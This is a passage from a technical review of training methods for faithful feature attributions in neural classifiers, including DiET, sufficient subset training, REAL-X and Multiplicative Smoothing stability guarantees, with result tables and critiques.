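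To score explanations, Xu and colleagues replace up to 20 per cent of the image with random pixels and average the fall in the prediction score. They do this once starting from the most relevant regions and once from the least relevant, then divide the first average by the second. A higher ratio is better. The table shows their results for gradients on ResNet-18. The third column is the ratio multiplied by its denominator, since the paper gives only those two figures.

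| Dataset and training | Fall, least relevant first | Fall, most relevant first | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.220 | 0.48 | 2.18 |
| CIFAR-10, saliency guided | 0.0146 | 0.25 | 17.1 |
| CIFAR-10, SCAAT | 0.00018 | 0.17 | 960 |
| PCAM, ordinary | 0.0032 | 0.25 | 78.1 |
| PCAM, saliency guided | 0.00625 | 0.24 | 38.4 |
| PCAM, SCAAT | 0.00023 | 0.24 | 1,030 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 0.0852 | 0.33 | 3.84 |
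| ImageNet, saliency guided | 0.0421 | 0.22 | 5.13 |
| ImageNet, SCAAT | 0.00098 | 0.31 | 321 |

On PCAM, a set of microscope images of lymph nodes, saliency guided training halved the ratio. SCAAT raised it greatly on all three datasets, but the whole gain came from the denominator. Removing the most relevant regions lowered the prediction score no more than it did after ordinary training, and much less on CIFAR-10. SCAAT trains the network to ignore changes to low-ranked pixels, and the denominator measures the effect of those changes. The low-ranked pixels have almost no effect on the new network, so this part of the explanation is accurate, but the higher ratio is not evidence that the high-ranked pixels are better chosen.

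Guesmi and colleagues were more interested in resistance to attack. On MNIST, under a strong attack with noise of 0.2, accuracy was 16.36 per cent after ordinary training, 49.08 per cent after saliency guided training and 55.69 per cent after their own method, ASGT. ASGT attacks each image, masks the low-gradient pixels of the result, and trains the network to make similar predictions on this masked image and the clean one. It makes sense that a network with small gradients over most of the image is harder to fool with small changes. But their numbers measure only robustness, because they judge the explanations only by looking at heat maps.

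### The 2026 versions

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues (2026) argue in *SaliencyDecor* that gradients are noisy because several internal features carry the same information, which spreads the gradient across all of them. Their method keeps the masking and the consistency loss and adds a penalty on correlations between internal features. On CIFAR-10 it reached 95.12 per cent accuracy, compared with 94.59 for ordinary training. Removing the correlations without masking gave only 81.40 per cent. They scored explanations only on MNIST, where the area under the accuracy curve was 5,353 with ordinary training, 4,459 with saliency guided training and 3,707 with SaliencyDecor.

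*AttnGen* (Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi, 2026) replaces gradients with attention scores, which the network produces without an extra backward pass. The task is to tell human DNA from worm DNA in sequences of 200 letters. With 10 per cent of the letters masked, accuracy was 96.73 per cent, compared with 95.83 for ordinary training and 95.88 for random masking with the same consistency loss. The choice of letters therefore seems to have mattered, although the differences are less than a percentage point and come from a single random seed. Masking 75 per cent of the letters reduced accuracy to 79.81 per cent.

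According to the published formula, however, the attention scores can't pick out a meaningful stretch of DNA. A letter's score is the average of the numbers in its embedding, rescaled across the sequence. The embedding depends only on whether the letter is A, C, G or T, so every A in a sequence gets the same score. The test of the explanations doesn't show whether the attention scores identify important letters, because it ranks letters by gradient. Masking the ten letters with the highest gradients lowered accuracy from 96.91 to 82.43 per cent, but the published results don't compare this with masking ten letters at random.

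### Reruns of the 2021 method

Several of these papers retrained networks with the original method. Each proposed a competing method, so none is a neutral replication, but they show how well the original accuracy results carry over to other experiments.

| Source | Data and network | Ordinary | Saliency guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ismail and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 92.0 | 91.5 |
| Xu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91.0 | 89.2 |
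| Karkehabadi and colleagues, *SaliencyDecor* | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.59 | 92.77 |
| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 68.7 | 65.3 |
| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet, VGG-16 | 74.4 | 68.4 |
| Karkehabadi and colleagues, *SMOOT* | CIFAR-10, transformer | 95.65 | 96.05 |
| Karkehabadi and colleagues, *SMOOT* | CIFAR-100, transformer | 75.75 | 78.10 |

Accuracy fell by almost 2 points in both CIFAR-10 reruns with the original architecture, compared with half a point in Ismail and colleagues' results. On ImageNet, it fell by 3.4 and 6.0 points. The small transformers gained accuracy, but the SMOOT experiments include no numerical score for their explanations.

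The explanation gain on MNIST varies even more. Saliency guided training reduced the area under the accuracy curve by 46 per cent in the original paper, 17 per cent in the SaliencyDecor rerun and 5 per cent in the SMOOT rerun. Both reruns also found a gain, but its size evidently depends on details of the network and the test.

### Distractor Erasure Tuning

Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, begin with a definition of the right answer. They split each input into a signal, which predicts the label, and a distractor, which doesn't. The signal is the smallest set of features that meets two conditions:

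p(y | signal) = p(y | x)

p(y | distractor) = p(y)

The signal is as informative about the label y as the whole input, and the distractor is uninformative. In a photograph of a camel, the sky is part of the distractor. The sand is part of the signal if camels in the dataset usually stand on sand, even though it is a shortcut. The signal is therefore defined by what predicts the label in a dataset, and a particular network may use only part of it.

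They prove that the smallest mask that preserves a model's output recovers the signal if the model gives the true class probabilities, the model is robust to the way the mask fills in the distractor, and the signal is not redundant. The two sensors fail the last condition. The signal has to include both, because leaving one out would make the distractor informative, but either one is as informative as both together.

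Nobody knows the signal in advance, so Distractor Erasure Tuning (DiET) alternates between finding a mask and adapting the model. It starts with a trained classifier f, which stays frozen, and a copy g. Each training image has its own mask m, which at first keeps the whole image. Let x̃ be the image with its hidden part filled with a uniform colour close to the dataset's average. Write ‖·‖ for the sum of absolute differences between two lists of probabilities.

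1. Hold g fixed and adjust the masks to minimise |m| + λ₁ ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖, where |m| is the amount of the image kept.
2. Round each mask so that it fully keeps or fully hides each region, hiding more in each round.
3. Hold the masks fixed and train g to minimise ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖ + λ₂ ‖f(x) − g(x)‖.
4. Repeat.

Both weights are 1. The last term keeps the copy's predictions on complete images close to those of the original classifier, and saliency guided training has no such term.

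Bhalla and colleagues built two datasets in which they knew which features carried the signal. Hard MNIST places a large digit on a coloured background among smaller digits and patches of noise. For the other dataset, they added a faint patch of noise to every chest X-ray labelled "normal". The classifier relied on this patch completely. When they moved it to the pneumonia images, accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 0.

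They scored attributions by intersection over union, which is the area where the attribution and the true signal overlap divided by the total area the two cover. A perfect match scores 1. For the last column, they first trained the classifier to have meaningless gradients concentrated in the top left corner, without reducing its accuracy.

| Attribution | Hard MNIST | Chest X-ray | Chest X-ray, manipulated gradients |
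|---|---|---|---|
| DiET | 0.461 | 0.821 | 0.631 |
| FullGrad | 0.389 | 0.528 | 0.004 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.295 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 0.045 | 0.000 |
| Gradient | 0.117 | 0.017 | 0.000 |

(FullGrad adds the gradients of internal bias terms to those of the input, and Grad-CAM makes a coarse map from a late convolutional layer.) DiET did best in all three columns. But a B-cos network, which is interpretable by design, scored 0.465 on Hard MNIST. The last column shows that a network can be accurate while its gradients point to irrelevant pixels, which is a concern for saliency guided training.

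The adapted copies gave the same prediction as the original classifier on at least 99.5 per cent of complete images. Masking also changed their predictions less. When the true distractor in Hard MNIST was hidden, the predicted probabilities changed by an average of 0.027 for DiET, 0.107 for the original classifier and 0.167 for one trained on random masks. Training on random masks therefore did worse than no masked training. DiET uses a consistency loss and trains only for the masks it finds, while the classifier trained on random masks had no such loss and had to handle every possible mask.

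Bhalla and colleagues tested DiET on photographs of faces, where the signal was not known in advance, using a model that classified hair as dark, blonde or grey. With 60 per cent of the image hidden, accuracy was 96.7 per cent when DiET chose distractor regions to hide, 82.6 per cent when the regions were random and 39.2 per cent when DiET hid the signal first. The masks also showed that the classifier used wrinkles and bow ties to predict grey hair, which the researchers had not expected.

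DiET is circular too, since the current model determines the masks and then learns to depend on what they keep. Starting from a trained classifier and copying its predictions limits the drift, but two models can agree on every ordinary input and still use different features, as with the sensors. The X-ray result is the strongest evidence here that masked training can lead to a true explanation, because researchers had independently established what the original classifier used by moving the patch. It is also an easy case, because the patch was the only cue the classifier relied on, which left the copy few other ways to match its predictions.

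## Training a model to name a short sufficient set of inputs

DiET optimises a separate mask for every training image. A network can instead learn to output a mask with each prediction, marking a short list of features that is supposed to be enough to produce that prediction.

### Sufficient subset training

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, train a network with two outputs that share the same hidden layers. One is the usual list of class probabilities. The other gives every feature a score between 0 and 1, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the subset S. Their method, sufficient subset training (SST), runs the network twice at each step:

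1. Run it on the complete input to get a predicted class and a subset S.
2. Keep the features in S, replace all the others, and run the network on this masked copy.

The loss has three parts:

loss = prediction loss + λ × faithfulness loss + ξ × size loss

The prediction loss is the cross-entropy between the first prediction and the true label. The faithfulness loss is the cross-entropy between the second prediction and the class the network chose in the first pass. The size loss is the sum of the feature scores. Bassan and colleagues fix λ at 1 and search for a good ξ.

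The faithfulness loss compares the masked prediction with a class, whereas a consistency loss compares it with a list of probabilities. If the network gives "positive" a probability of 0.6 on a complete review, the faithfulness loss is lowest when it gives "positive" a probability of 1.0 on the subset. This fits the pass-or-fail definition of a sufficient subset, but it can make the network far more confident on the subset than on the whole review.

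The threshold makes training difficult because a tiny change in a feature's score almost never carries it across 0.5, so the gradient of the faithfulness loss with respect to the scores is zero almost everywhere. Unless the code substitutes another gradient, this loss trains the network to classify from whatever S contains but does little to improve the choice of S. One of the MNIST results is consistent with this. As ξ approached zero, S settled at 50 per cent of the pixels instead of growing towards the whole image, which is always sufficient. Bassan and colleagues' explanation is that when ξ is near zero, the part of the network that produces the scores hardly changes from its random starting state, which selects an arbitrary half of the pixels.

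### Three standards of sufficiency

Whether S is sufficient depends on what replaces the other features. Bassan and colleagues use three standards and train a separate network for each:

- **Baseline:** the predicted class must survive one fixed replacement, such as black pixels or MASK tokens.
- **Probabilistic:** it must survive random replacements with probability at least 1 − δ.
- **Robust:** it must survive every change of at most ε to each hidden feature. Training can't try every change, so it runs an adversarial attack on the hidden features, taking ten gradient steps towards a wrong answer.

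The robust standard is less strict than it sounds, because in the main experiments ε is only 0.12 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. A black pixel can turn dark grey but never white, so a handwritten digit stays plainly visible. If no change of this size alters a network's prediction, even the empty set is sufficient. A small robust subset may therefore show only that the network is hard to attack.

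On MNIST, robust subsets averaged 1.42 per cent of the image, or about 11 of its 784 pixels. The prediction stayed the same under the attack for 99.28 per cent of test images. When the other pixels were set to black instead, it stayed the same for only 11.82 per cent, close to what guessing among ten digits would give. Subsets from baseline training kept the prediction for at least 96 per cent of images under all three standards, but they averaged 23.69 per cent of the image.

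### Why not search for the smallest subset?

The alternative is to search for the smallest sufficient subset of inputs without changing the network. Bassan and colleagues prove that this is intractable for networks with ReLU units, the most common kind. With a fixed baseline, the problem is NP-complete. The robust version is harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete), because checking even one candidate subset requires showing that no attack on the hidden features succeeds. The probabilistic version is NP^PP-hard, because checking a candidate means counting the replacements that preserve the class.

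Finding a nearly smallest sufficient subset is also hard. With n features, getting within a factor of n^(1−c) of the smallest size is NP-hard for the baseline and probabilistic standards, for any small positive constant c. This rules out almost any useful guarantee, because the whole input is already within a factor of n of the smallest size (unless the empty set is sufficient). For the robust standard, getting within a factor of n^(½−c) is again Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

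The baseline case has a short proof. Take a logical formula with m variables, and suppose nobody can tell whether any setting of them makes it true. Build a network that has those variables and many spare ones as its n inputs, and that outputs 1 if the formula is true or if every input is 1. Now explain its output on an input of all 1s, with all 0s as the baseline. Keeping a feature sets it to 1, and masking it sets it to 0. If some setting makes the formula true, at most m features are enough, but otherwise all n are needed. Even a very rough estimate of the smallest size would therefore solve the formula. (Bassan and colleagues use this construction without the spare inputs for their exact result. Their proof of the approximation result uses a different one, which fails because the smallest subset in it is easy to approximate within a factor of two. The spare inputs repair the proof.)

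These are worst-case results, so a heuristic search may still do well on real networks. SST does not overcome these limits. It produces a subset quickly, but does not guarantee that the subset is sufficient or the smallest.

### How it compares with searching

Bassan and colleagues compared SST with three search methods: Anchors, SIS (which removes the least important features one at a time), and a gradient-based search. In each pair of figures below, the first is the average percentage of the image that the subset takes up, and the second is the percentage of test images for which the subset passed the robust test.

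| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Seconds per ImageNet explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 8.98, 97.51 | 20.88, 86.47 | 20.29, 88.94 | 118.6 |
| SIS | 2.35, 98.08 | 0.87, 84.64 | 0.15, 77.32 | 262.4 |
| Gradient search | 40.36, 97.56 | 60.70, 92.41 | 78.97, 90.92 | 266.5 |
| SST | 1.42, 99.28 | 12.99, 90.43 | 0.46, 80.88 | about 0.0001 |

SST was the best method overall only on MNIST. On the other datasets, it offered a compromise between small subsets and reliable ones. Accuracy on complete images rose by 0.15 points on MNIST but fell by 1.96 on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet.

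The clearest gain from SST is faster explanations, but the model takes longer to train. Training on ImageNet took 287,057 seconds with SST, compared with 74,142 for ordinary training. SIS could produce about 810 explanations in the extra time, so SST saves time overall only for someone who wants more than that.

The case for SST is weaker on text. For IMDB film reviews with MASK tokens as the baseline, SST kept 28.96 per cent of the tokens and its subsets were sufficient 98.05 per cent of the time. SIS kept fewer tokens (22.57 per cent), and its subsets were sufficient almost as often (97.89 per cent). On SNLI, SST's subsets were sufficient much more often than those of SIS (95.88 against 49.29 per cent), but were three times as large. Accuracy fell by less than a point on both datasets.

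The search methods explained ordinary networks, while SST explained networks trained on masked or attacked inputs. Part of SST's advantage may therefore come from networks that perform better on the test rather than from better subsets. Running SIS on the SST networks would separate these two effects. Some of the subset sizes also look suspicious because they are close to the arbitrary half with which training starts. With random replacements, SST kept 49.7 per cent of the tokens on IMDB and 53.69 per cent on SNLI, and with a black baseline it kept 50.8 per cent of the input on CIFAR-10. Testing a random half of the features on the same networks would show whether the choice of features mattered.

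### How a selector can signal the answer

L2X trains a selector and a predictor together. The selector reads the whole input, and the predictor sees only the features the selector keeps. INVASE has the same design. Any such pair can learn to cheat by using the choice of features to encode the answer, as L2X did when it signalled each digit through its choice of a single pixel.

XOR makes a small example, because an honest explanation has to keep both features, a and b. Suppose each kept feature costs 0.1. A selector could instead keep a whenever the label is 1, and keep nothing whenever it is 0. A predictor that trains alongside it soon learns that a visible feature means 1, whatever its value. The total losses, with natural logarithms, are:

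| What the selector keeps | Predictor trained with the selector | Predictor trained on random masks |
|---|---|---|
| Both features | 0 + 0.20 = 0.20 | 0 + 0.20 = 0.20 |
| a if the label is 1, otherwise nothing | 0 + 0.05 = 0.05 | 0.69 + 0.05 = 0.74 |
| Nothing | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Joint training favors encoding the label in the choice of features over selecting the features that actually determine it, because the encoding gives perfect accuracy with a shorter list. Jethani and colleagues prove that whenever the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best joint solution never keeps more than one feature.

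A subtler version leaves out features that determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If troponin is abnormal, heart imaging best predicts whether the patient will die, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can keep only the imaging for patients with abnormal troponin and only the X-ray for the rest. The predictor can then infer the troponin result from which of the two it receives, so troponin never appears in the explanation, although it matters for every patient.

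Their remedy, REAL-X, is in the last column of the table. The predictor trains on random masks, and the selector's choices never influence it. The selector then looks for the smallest set of inputs from which this predictor gets the label right. Encoding the label in the choice of inputs doesn't help the selector, because input a was visible equally often for labels 0 and 1 during the predictor's training.

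On three artificial datasets with a troponin-like feature, REAL-X selected that feature every time, while the jointly trained methods selected it in 24 to 62 per cent of cases. On MNIST, all the methods predicted digits well from their own selections, but EVAL-X, the separate grader, was 86.7 per cent accurate on REAL-X's selections and 50.3 per cent on INVASE's. That comparison favours REAL-X because its predictor is trained in the same way as the grader. In a more independent test, two radiologists ranked four methods on 50 chest X-rays of enlarged hearts by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, against 2.29 for the runner-up. This is good evidence that experts find its explanations plausible, but not that the explanations are faithful.

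However, on one of the artificial datasets, 10.7 per cent of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3 per cent for INVASE. Jethani and colleagues attribute the extra errors to the requirement that the predictor work from random selections.

SST has no such separation, since one network both selects and predicts. Its faithfulness scores come from that same network, so they would not reveal a code. The MNIST baseline subsets averaged about 186 pixels, far more than a code needs, but the size penalty was so weak (ξ = 10⁻⁷) that it did little to push training toward smaller subsets.

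### Hiding the mask itself

Another approach keeps joint training but tries to make the mask unreadable. In *Hide&Seek*, the selector gives each feature a number m between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives

z = m × x + (1 − m) × x̂

where x̂ is a random draw from that feature's values in the dataset. Because a replaced temperature looks like any other temperature, the predictor can't easily tell which features the selector dropped. The size penalty starts near zero and grows with the square of training time, so the networks first learn to predict and only later to economise.

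*Hide&Seek* also proves that the troponin problem is wider than Jethani and colleagues had shown. If only the sign of a feature matters, a selector can hide the feature whenever it is negative, and the predictor can treat a blank as negative. For a feature that is negative half the time, the explanation can then omit it in half of all cases without losing accuracy. INVASE came very close to this, identifying such a feature about 51 per cent of the time, while the median for *Hide&Seek* was 100 per cent. *Hide&Seek* ran in 5 seconds, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE. It was less precise on real credit-card records with artificial labels, where between 28 and 39 per cent of the features it selected were irrelevant in the three tests with a sign-dependent feature.

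A selector that chooses its mask using the input can leak information about the label, even if the mask is all-or-nothing and the replacements follow the conditional distribution given the kept features. The paper says these conditions make leakage impossible, which is true for masks chosen without using the input. Suppose two labels are equally common and one feature is a fair coin toss, independent of everything else. The selector keeps the coin when it matches the label (heads for 1, tails for 0) and otherwise lets a fresh toss replace it. The coin given to the predictor then matches the label three times in four, so it helps predict the label even though the original toss contains no information about it and the predictor can't tell whether the coin was replaced. Such a leak would put irrelevant features among those the selector keeps. On artificial data with independent features, the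 median share of irrelevant features was at most 4 per cent, which gives little sign of a leak. The larger shares on the credit-card records could partly come from a leak, but they could also come from the strong correlations between those features. A predictor trained on random masks avoids this leak because it has learned that the coin is irrelevant.

Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, apply a similar mixture to photographs and medical scans. One network draws the mask, and the hidden parts become random noise with the same mean and spread as the image. A ResNet-18 then classifies both the masked and the complete version. Training adds up five losses with equal weight:

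- the classification loss on the complete image
- the classification loss on the masked image
- a consistency loss, the squared distance between the network's internal representations of the two versions
- a smoothness loss, which penalises differences between neighbouring mask values
- a sparsity loss, which pulls the mask values towards a chosen distribution with most values near 0 or 1

The chosen distribution has a mean of about 0.29, so the method is designed to keep a fixed share of every image rather than find the smallest sufficient region. On ultrasound scans, hiding the black border was nearly enough to meet the target, and the mask often kept most of the scan itself.

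Removing losses one at a time showed what each contributes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the full method was 73.81 per cent accurate on complete images and 67.19 per cent on masked ones. Without the sparsity loss, both figures rose to 74.92 per cent, but the masks were almost uniformly white, so they kept nearly everything. Training for accuracy alone gives a network no reason to leave anything out, so conciseness comes entirely from the sparsity loss, which here lowered accuracy on masked images by almost 8 points. The drop was smaller on ImageNet, where the method was 68.02 per cent accurate on masked images, compared with 70.22 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-18.

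Formby and colleagues describe the visible regions as causally sufficient, because the classifier can produce its prediction from the masked image alone. But the network that produces the mask receives the whole image and trains jointly with the classifier. Noise is also easy to distinguish from a photograph, so the classifier can detect the mask's outline. A bird-shaped mask would help identify a bird even if the visible pixels were useless. EVAL-X, or a classifier given only the masks, could measure how much the outline contributes.

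### Is a short explanation a good one?

A network can make a prediction from a very small subset of its inputs that means nothing to a person. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, used SIS to find small sets of pixels that kept a network at least 99 per cent confident when every other pixel was set to the average colour. For three ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, these sets looked like scattered dots and averaged between 2.2 and 2.5 per cent of the image, or about 25 of 1,024 pixels.

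When Carter and colleagues kept only the best 5 per cent of the pixels in each image, a ResNet-20's accuracy was 92.48 per cent, compared with 92.52 per cent on complete images, and its average confidence was slightly higher. Four people who saw such images classified 19.2 per cent correctly. Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a network confidently classifies an image from pixels that mean nothing to a person.

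One possible reason is that the network relies on cues that people can't see. Another is that inputs like these are unfamiliar to an ordinary network, so a long search will find some that happen to give the desired answer. To rule out the second, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the 5 per cent subsets alone. Those with the same design as the original network reached 92.49 per cent accuracy, which the researchers take as proof that the pixels contain real statistical patterns.

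The retraining test has the weakness that Jethani and colleagues identified, because the choice of pixels can itself carry the answer. Carter and colleagues' other results suggest that it did:

| Network that chose the pixels | New network trained on them | Its accuracy | Usual accuracy of that design on complete images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-20 | 94.88 | 92.52 |
| ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | 94.88 | 93.69 |
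| ResNet-20 | ResNet-18 | 92.53 | 95.17 |
| ResNet-20 | VGG-16 | 92.47 | 93.69 |

A ResNet-20 was more accurate with the 5 per cent of pixels chosen by a ResNet-18 than it normally is with all of them. In every row, the new network's accuracy is close to that of the network that chose the pixels. The simplest explanation is that the chosen pixels encoded the first network's prediction.

Other evidence for overinterpretation doesn't depend on retraining. Images that a network misclassified had smaller sufficient subsets than images it classified correctly, even though it was less confident about the misclassified images, which would normally make their subsets larger. On ImageNet, the subset for a giant panda included bamboo, and the subset for a traffic light consisted of sky. These are plausible shortcuts, and an explanation that showed the panda's face instead might appeal to readers but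 misreport what the network used.

Carter and colleagues treat larger sufficient subsets as an improvement, and they tried two ways to get them. Input dropout, a simple form of masked training, set a random 20 per cent of pixels to zero in both training and testing. Ensembling averaged the outputs of several separately trained networks. Both methods made the subsets larger, though the paper plots the increase without giving figures. For ResNet-18, input dropout lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 95.17 to 94.15 per cent but raised it on corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy photographs, from 75.08 to 80.35 per cent. An ensemble of five networks raised both accuracies, to 96.07 and 77.00 per cent.

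This is the opposite of what SST aims for, and there is a good argument for it. A network that needs several independent cues to be confident is harder to mislead than one that needs only a few pixels, and a faithful explanation of it has to be longer. Carter and colleagues also argue that larger subsets are more meaningful to people, whose accuracy rose to 40.0 per cent when they saw 30 per cent of the pixels and to 68.2 per cent when they saw half. But a picture is easier to recognise when more of it is visible, however the pixels are chosen, and the researchers didn't test people on randomly chosen pixels.

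Subset size is also a poor way to compare networks, because it depends on how confident they are. Carter and colleagues rescaled a ResNet-18's outputs so that its confidence better matched its accuracy. Rescaling changes neither the predicted classes nor the features the network uses, yet the average subset grew from 2.53 to 3.54 per cent of the image. The second average covers fewer images, because fewer reached 99 per cent confidence after rescaling. Averaging several networks' predictions can also lower confidence, so an ensemble may need more pixels to reach 99 per cent even if each member still relies on the same few pixels.

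## Guarantees that a prediction survives masking

A sufficient subset preserves the predicted class when all other features are masked, but revealing some of them can still change the class. Suppose a classifier classifies the review "hardly superb at first, but it won me over" as positive. It also classifies "superb" alone as positive, so that word is a sufficient subset. Revealing "hardly" as well changes the prediction to negative.

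Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) give a similar example for images in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*. A vision transformer recognises a loggerhead turtle from the patches LIME selects, but predicts "coral reef" once three more patches are visible. We can't tell from the change of class whether those patches contain real evidence of a reef or the new outline confused the network, as black squares did with the flatworm.

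### What counts as stable

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, call an explanation stable if the network predicts the same class from the selected features alone and with any combination of other features added. Adding all the other features gives the full input, so a stable explanation is always sufficient, but a sufficient one may not be stable, as the "superb" example shows.

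With n features, k of them selected, there are 2^(n−k) sets to check. For an image of 64 patches with 16 selected, that is about 280 trillion. Xue and colleagues therefore settle for two weaker properties:

- **Incrementally stable with radius r:** the class stays the same when any r or fewer hidden features return.
- **Decrementally stable with radius r:** the class is the same as for S whenever the network sees the full input minus any r or fewer unselected features.

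The robust standard in sufficient subset training is a different condition because it changes the hidden features slightly instead of removing them. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) certifies another property, that an attribution map withstands small changes to the input.

### Multiplicative Smoothing

Nobody can prove much about an arbitrary neural network's response to masks. Multiplicative Smoothing, or MuS, replaces the classifier h with an averaged version that changes slowly as features come and go:

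1. Draw a random mask that keeps each feature with probability λ. (This λ is a probability, not the weight of a consistency loss.)
2. Apply it to the input. Features that the explanation has already hidden stay hidden.
3. Run h on the result.
4. Repeat with other random masks and average the class probabilities.

Most smoothing methods add noise instead. Adding noise to a mask would turn some of its zeros into small numbers, which would partly reveal the hidden features. Multiplying the mask by a second mask avoids this because it can only hide more.

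Write g_c(S) for the averaged probability of class c when only the features in S are available. The theorem holds for any classifier h and any input:

|g_c(S) − g_c(T)| ≤ λ × d

where d is the number of features that are in one of the sets S and T but not in the other. The proof is short. Use the same random mask for both sets. The two masked inputs are identical unless the random mask keeps at least one of the d features, which happens with probability at most λd. When they are identical, h gives the same output for both. When they differ, the two probabilities can't be more than 1 apart. The averages therefore differ by at most λd.

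If r features return, the leading class A can lose at most λr and the runner-up B can gain at most λr. The order can't reverse while the gap between them is larger than 2λr, which gives the certified radius:

r = [ g_A(S) − g_B(S) ] / 2λ

For example, suppose λ = 1/8 and the averaged classifier gives the top two classes probabilities of 0.80 and 0.15 given only the selected patches. The radius is 0.65 / 0.25 = 2.6, so restoring any two patches cannot change the predicted class. In the worst case, two patches would bring the probabilities to 0.55 and 0.40. A third could bring them to 0.425 and 0.525, which would change the class, so the guarantee covers at most two patches.

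The decremental radius uses the same formula, with the gap measured on the full input. It doesn't depend on which features the explanation selected, as long as the model predicts the same class from those features as from the full input.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The gap can't exceed 1, so no radius can exceed 1/(2λ). The limit is four features at λ = 1/8, one at λ = 1/2, and none at larger λ. In the image with 16 of 64 patches selected, the guarantees at λ = 1/8 can cover at most the masks that reveal up to four of the 48 hidden patches and those that reveal at least 44. Masks that reveal between five and 43 have no guarantee.

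Lowering λ raises the limit but gives the classifier less of the input. At λ = 1/8, h receives on average two of the 16 selected patches. Both radii would have to reach 24 to cover every mask, so λ could be at most 1/48. The classifier would then receive a third of a patch on average and would have to predict with complete confidence, so in practice this method can't establish full stability for such an explanation.

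Computing the average exactly would take 2^n runs of h if each feature were masked independently. The proof doesn't require independence, because it uses only the probability that each feature is kept. Xue and colleagues assign each feature one of q positions on a circle, rotate the circle by a random number of positions, and keep the features that land in a fixed arc covering a share λ of it. There are only q rotations, so q runs give the exact average and the guarantee has no sampling error. They mostly used q = 64, and report good results with q = 16.

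For their main test, the researchers used SHAP to select the top quarter of patches in each of 2,000 ImageNet images. According to their blog, DebugML, with λ = 1/8 about 20 per cent of the images had an explanation that was both sufficient and incrementally stable with a radius of at least 1 per cent of the image. One patch is 1.6 per cent of the image, so a radius between 1 and 1.6 per cent wouldn't cover a single patch.

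The true radii may be much larger than the certified ones. On 250 images, Xue and colleagues searched for added patches that would change the class, and the radii they found often covered up to half the input. The search can miss a combination of patches that changes the class, so it may overestimate the true radius, which is at least as large as the certified one.

### Accuracy and fine-tuning

The guarantee describes the averaged classifier, which is less accurate than the original. An early draft of *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* gives accuracies, in per cent, using 64 random masks per input:

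| Classifier and data | λ = 1 (no smoothing) | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 89.3 | 80.9 | 66.3 |
| RoBERTa, emotions in tweets | 83.4 | 72.7 | 39.8 |

At λ = 0.5, where MuS can certify one feature at most, both classifiers have lost 8 to 11 points of accuracy. Jin and colleagues suggest that transformers generally lose accuracy more gradually than ResNets because transformers are trained with random masking. RoBERTa's drop at λ = 0.25 is consistent with this, since that setting hides 75 per cent of tokens, far more than its pretraining did. Some of the loss is also unavoidable, because the tweets average 28 tokens and the classifier sees only about seven of them.

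Xue and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of each network for each λ, although the draft describes its classifiers as off-the-shelf. They used two randomly masked versions of every training input, one keeping a share λ of the features and one keeping half that share, to allow for the explanation's mask as well. (Their appendix gives these as the shares hidden, but their reasoning makes sense only if they are the shares kept.) The theorem doesn't require this training, but the training is meant to help in practice, because a classifier that performs poorly when given only two patches will have a small gap between its top two classes and so a small radius.

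Xue and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small for the two transformers and especially pronounced for ResNet-50. They don't compare the same network with and without masked fine-tuning, so how much the fine-tuning contributes is unknown. The figures in the table can't be used to estimate this, because the data and the way of drawing masks were different.

### Soft stability

Jin and colleagues ask how often the class survives instead of whether it always does. Their stability rate is

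τ_r = P[ the class from S′ is the class from S ]

where S′ is drawn at random, with equal probability, from all the sets that consist of S and at most r further features. A rate of 1 is the same as incremental stability with radius r, which they call hard stability.

To estimate the rate, draw N such sets, run the classifier on each, and count how often it predicts the same class. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if

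N ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = δ = 0.1, this gives 150 runs, whatever the size of the input or the network. If 145 of the 150 draws keep the predicted class, the estimate is 96.7 per cent, and we can be 90 per cent confident that the true rate is at least 86.7 per cent. Reducing ε to 0.01 would take about 15,000 runs. The method works on any classifier without smoothing or retraining.

The rate can differ between explanations that look alike. In an example from DebugML, LIME and SHAP select largely the same patches of an image, but the rate at radius 2 is 0.37 for LIME and 0.76 for SHAP.

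Jin and colleagues also use sampling to certify hard stability, which takes only 22 draws at ε = δ = 0.1. If the class stays the same in every draw, then with 90 per cent confidence at most a tenth of the possible additions change it. This is a much weaker guarantee than the one MuS proves. Suppose 147 patches are hidden and one of them would change the class if it alone were restored. At radius 1 there are 148 equally likely sets, including S itself, and even 150 draws would miss the set that changes the class 36 per cent of the time.

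When 147 patches are hidden, the rate at radius 147 is almost no evidence of how the model behaves when nearly the whole image is visible. Most of the possible sets of added patches contain about half of the 147, so a draw at that radius adds about 74 patches on average, and fewer than one draw in a thousand adds more than 93.

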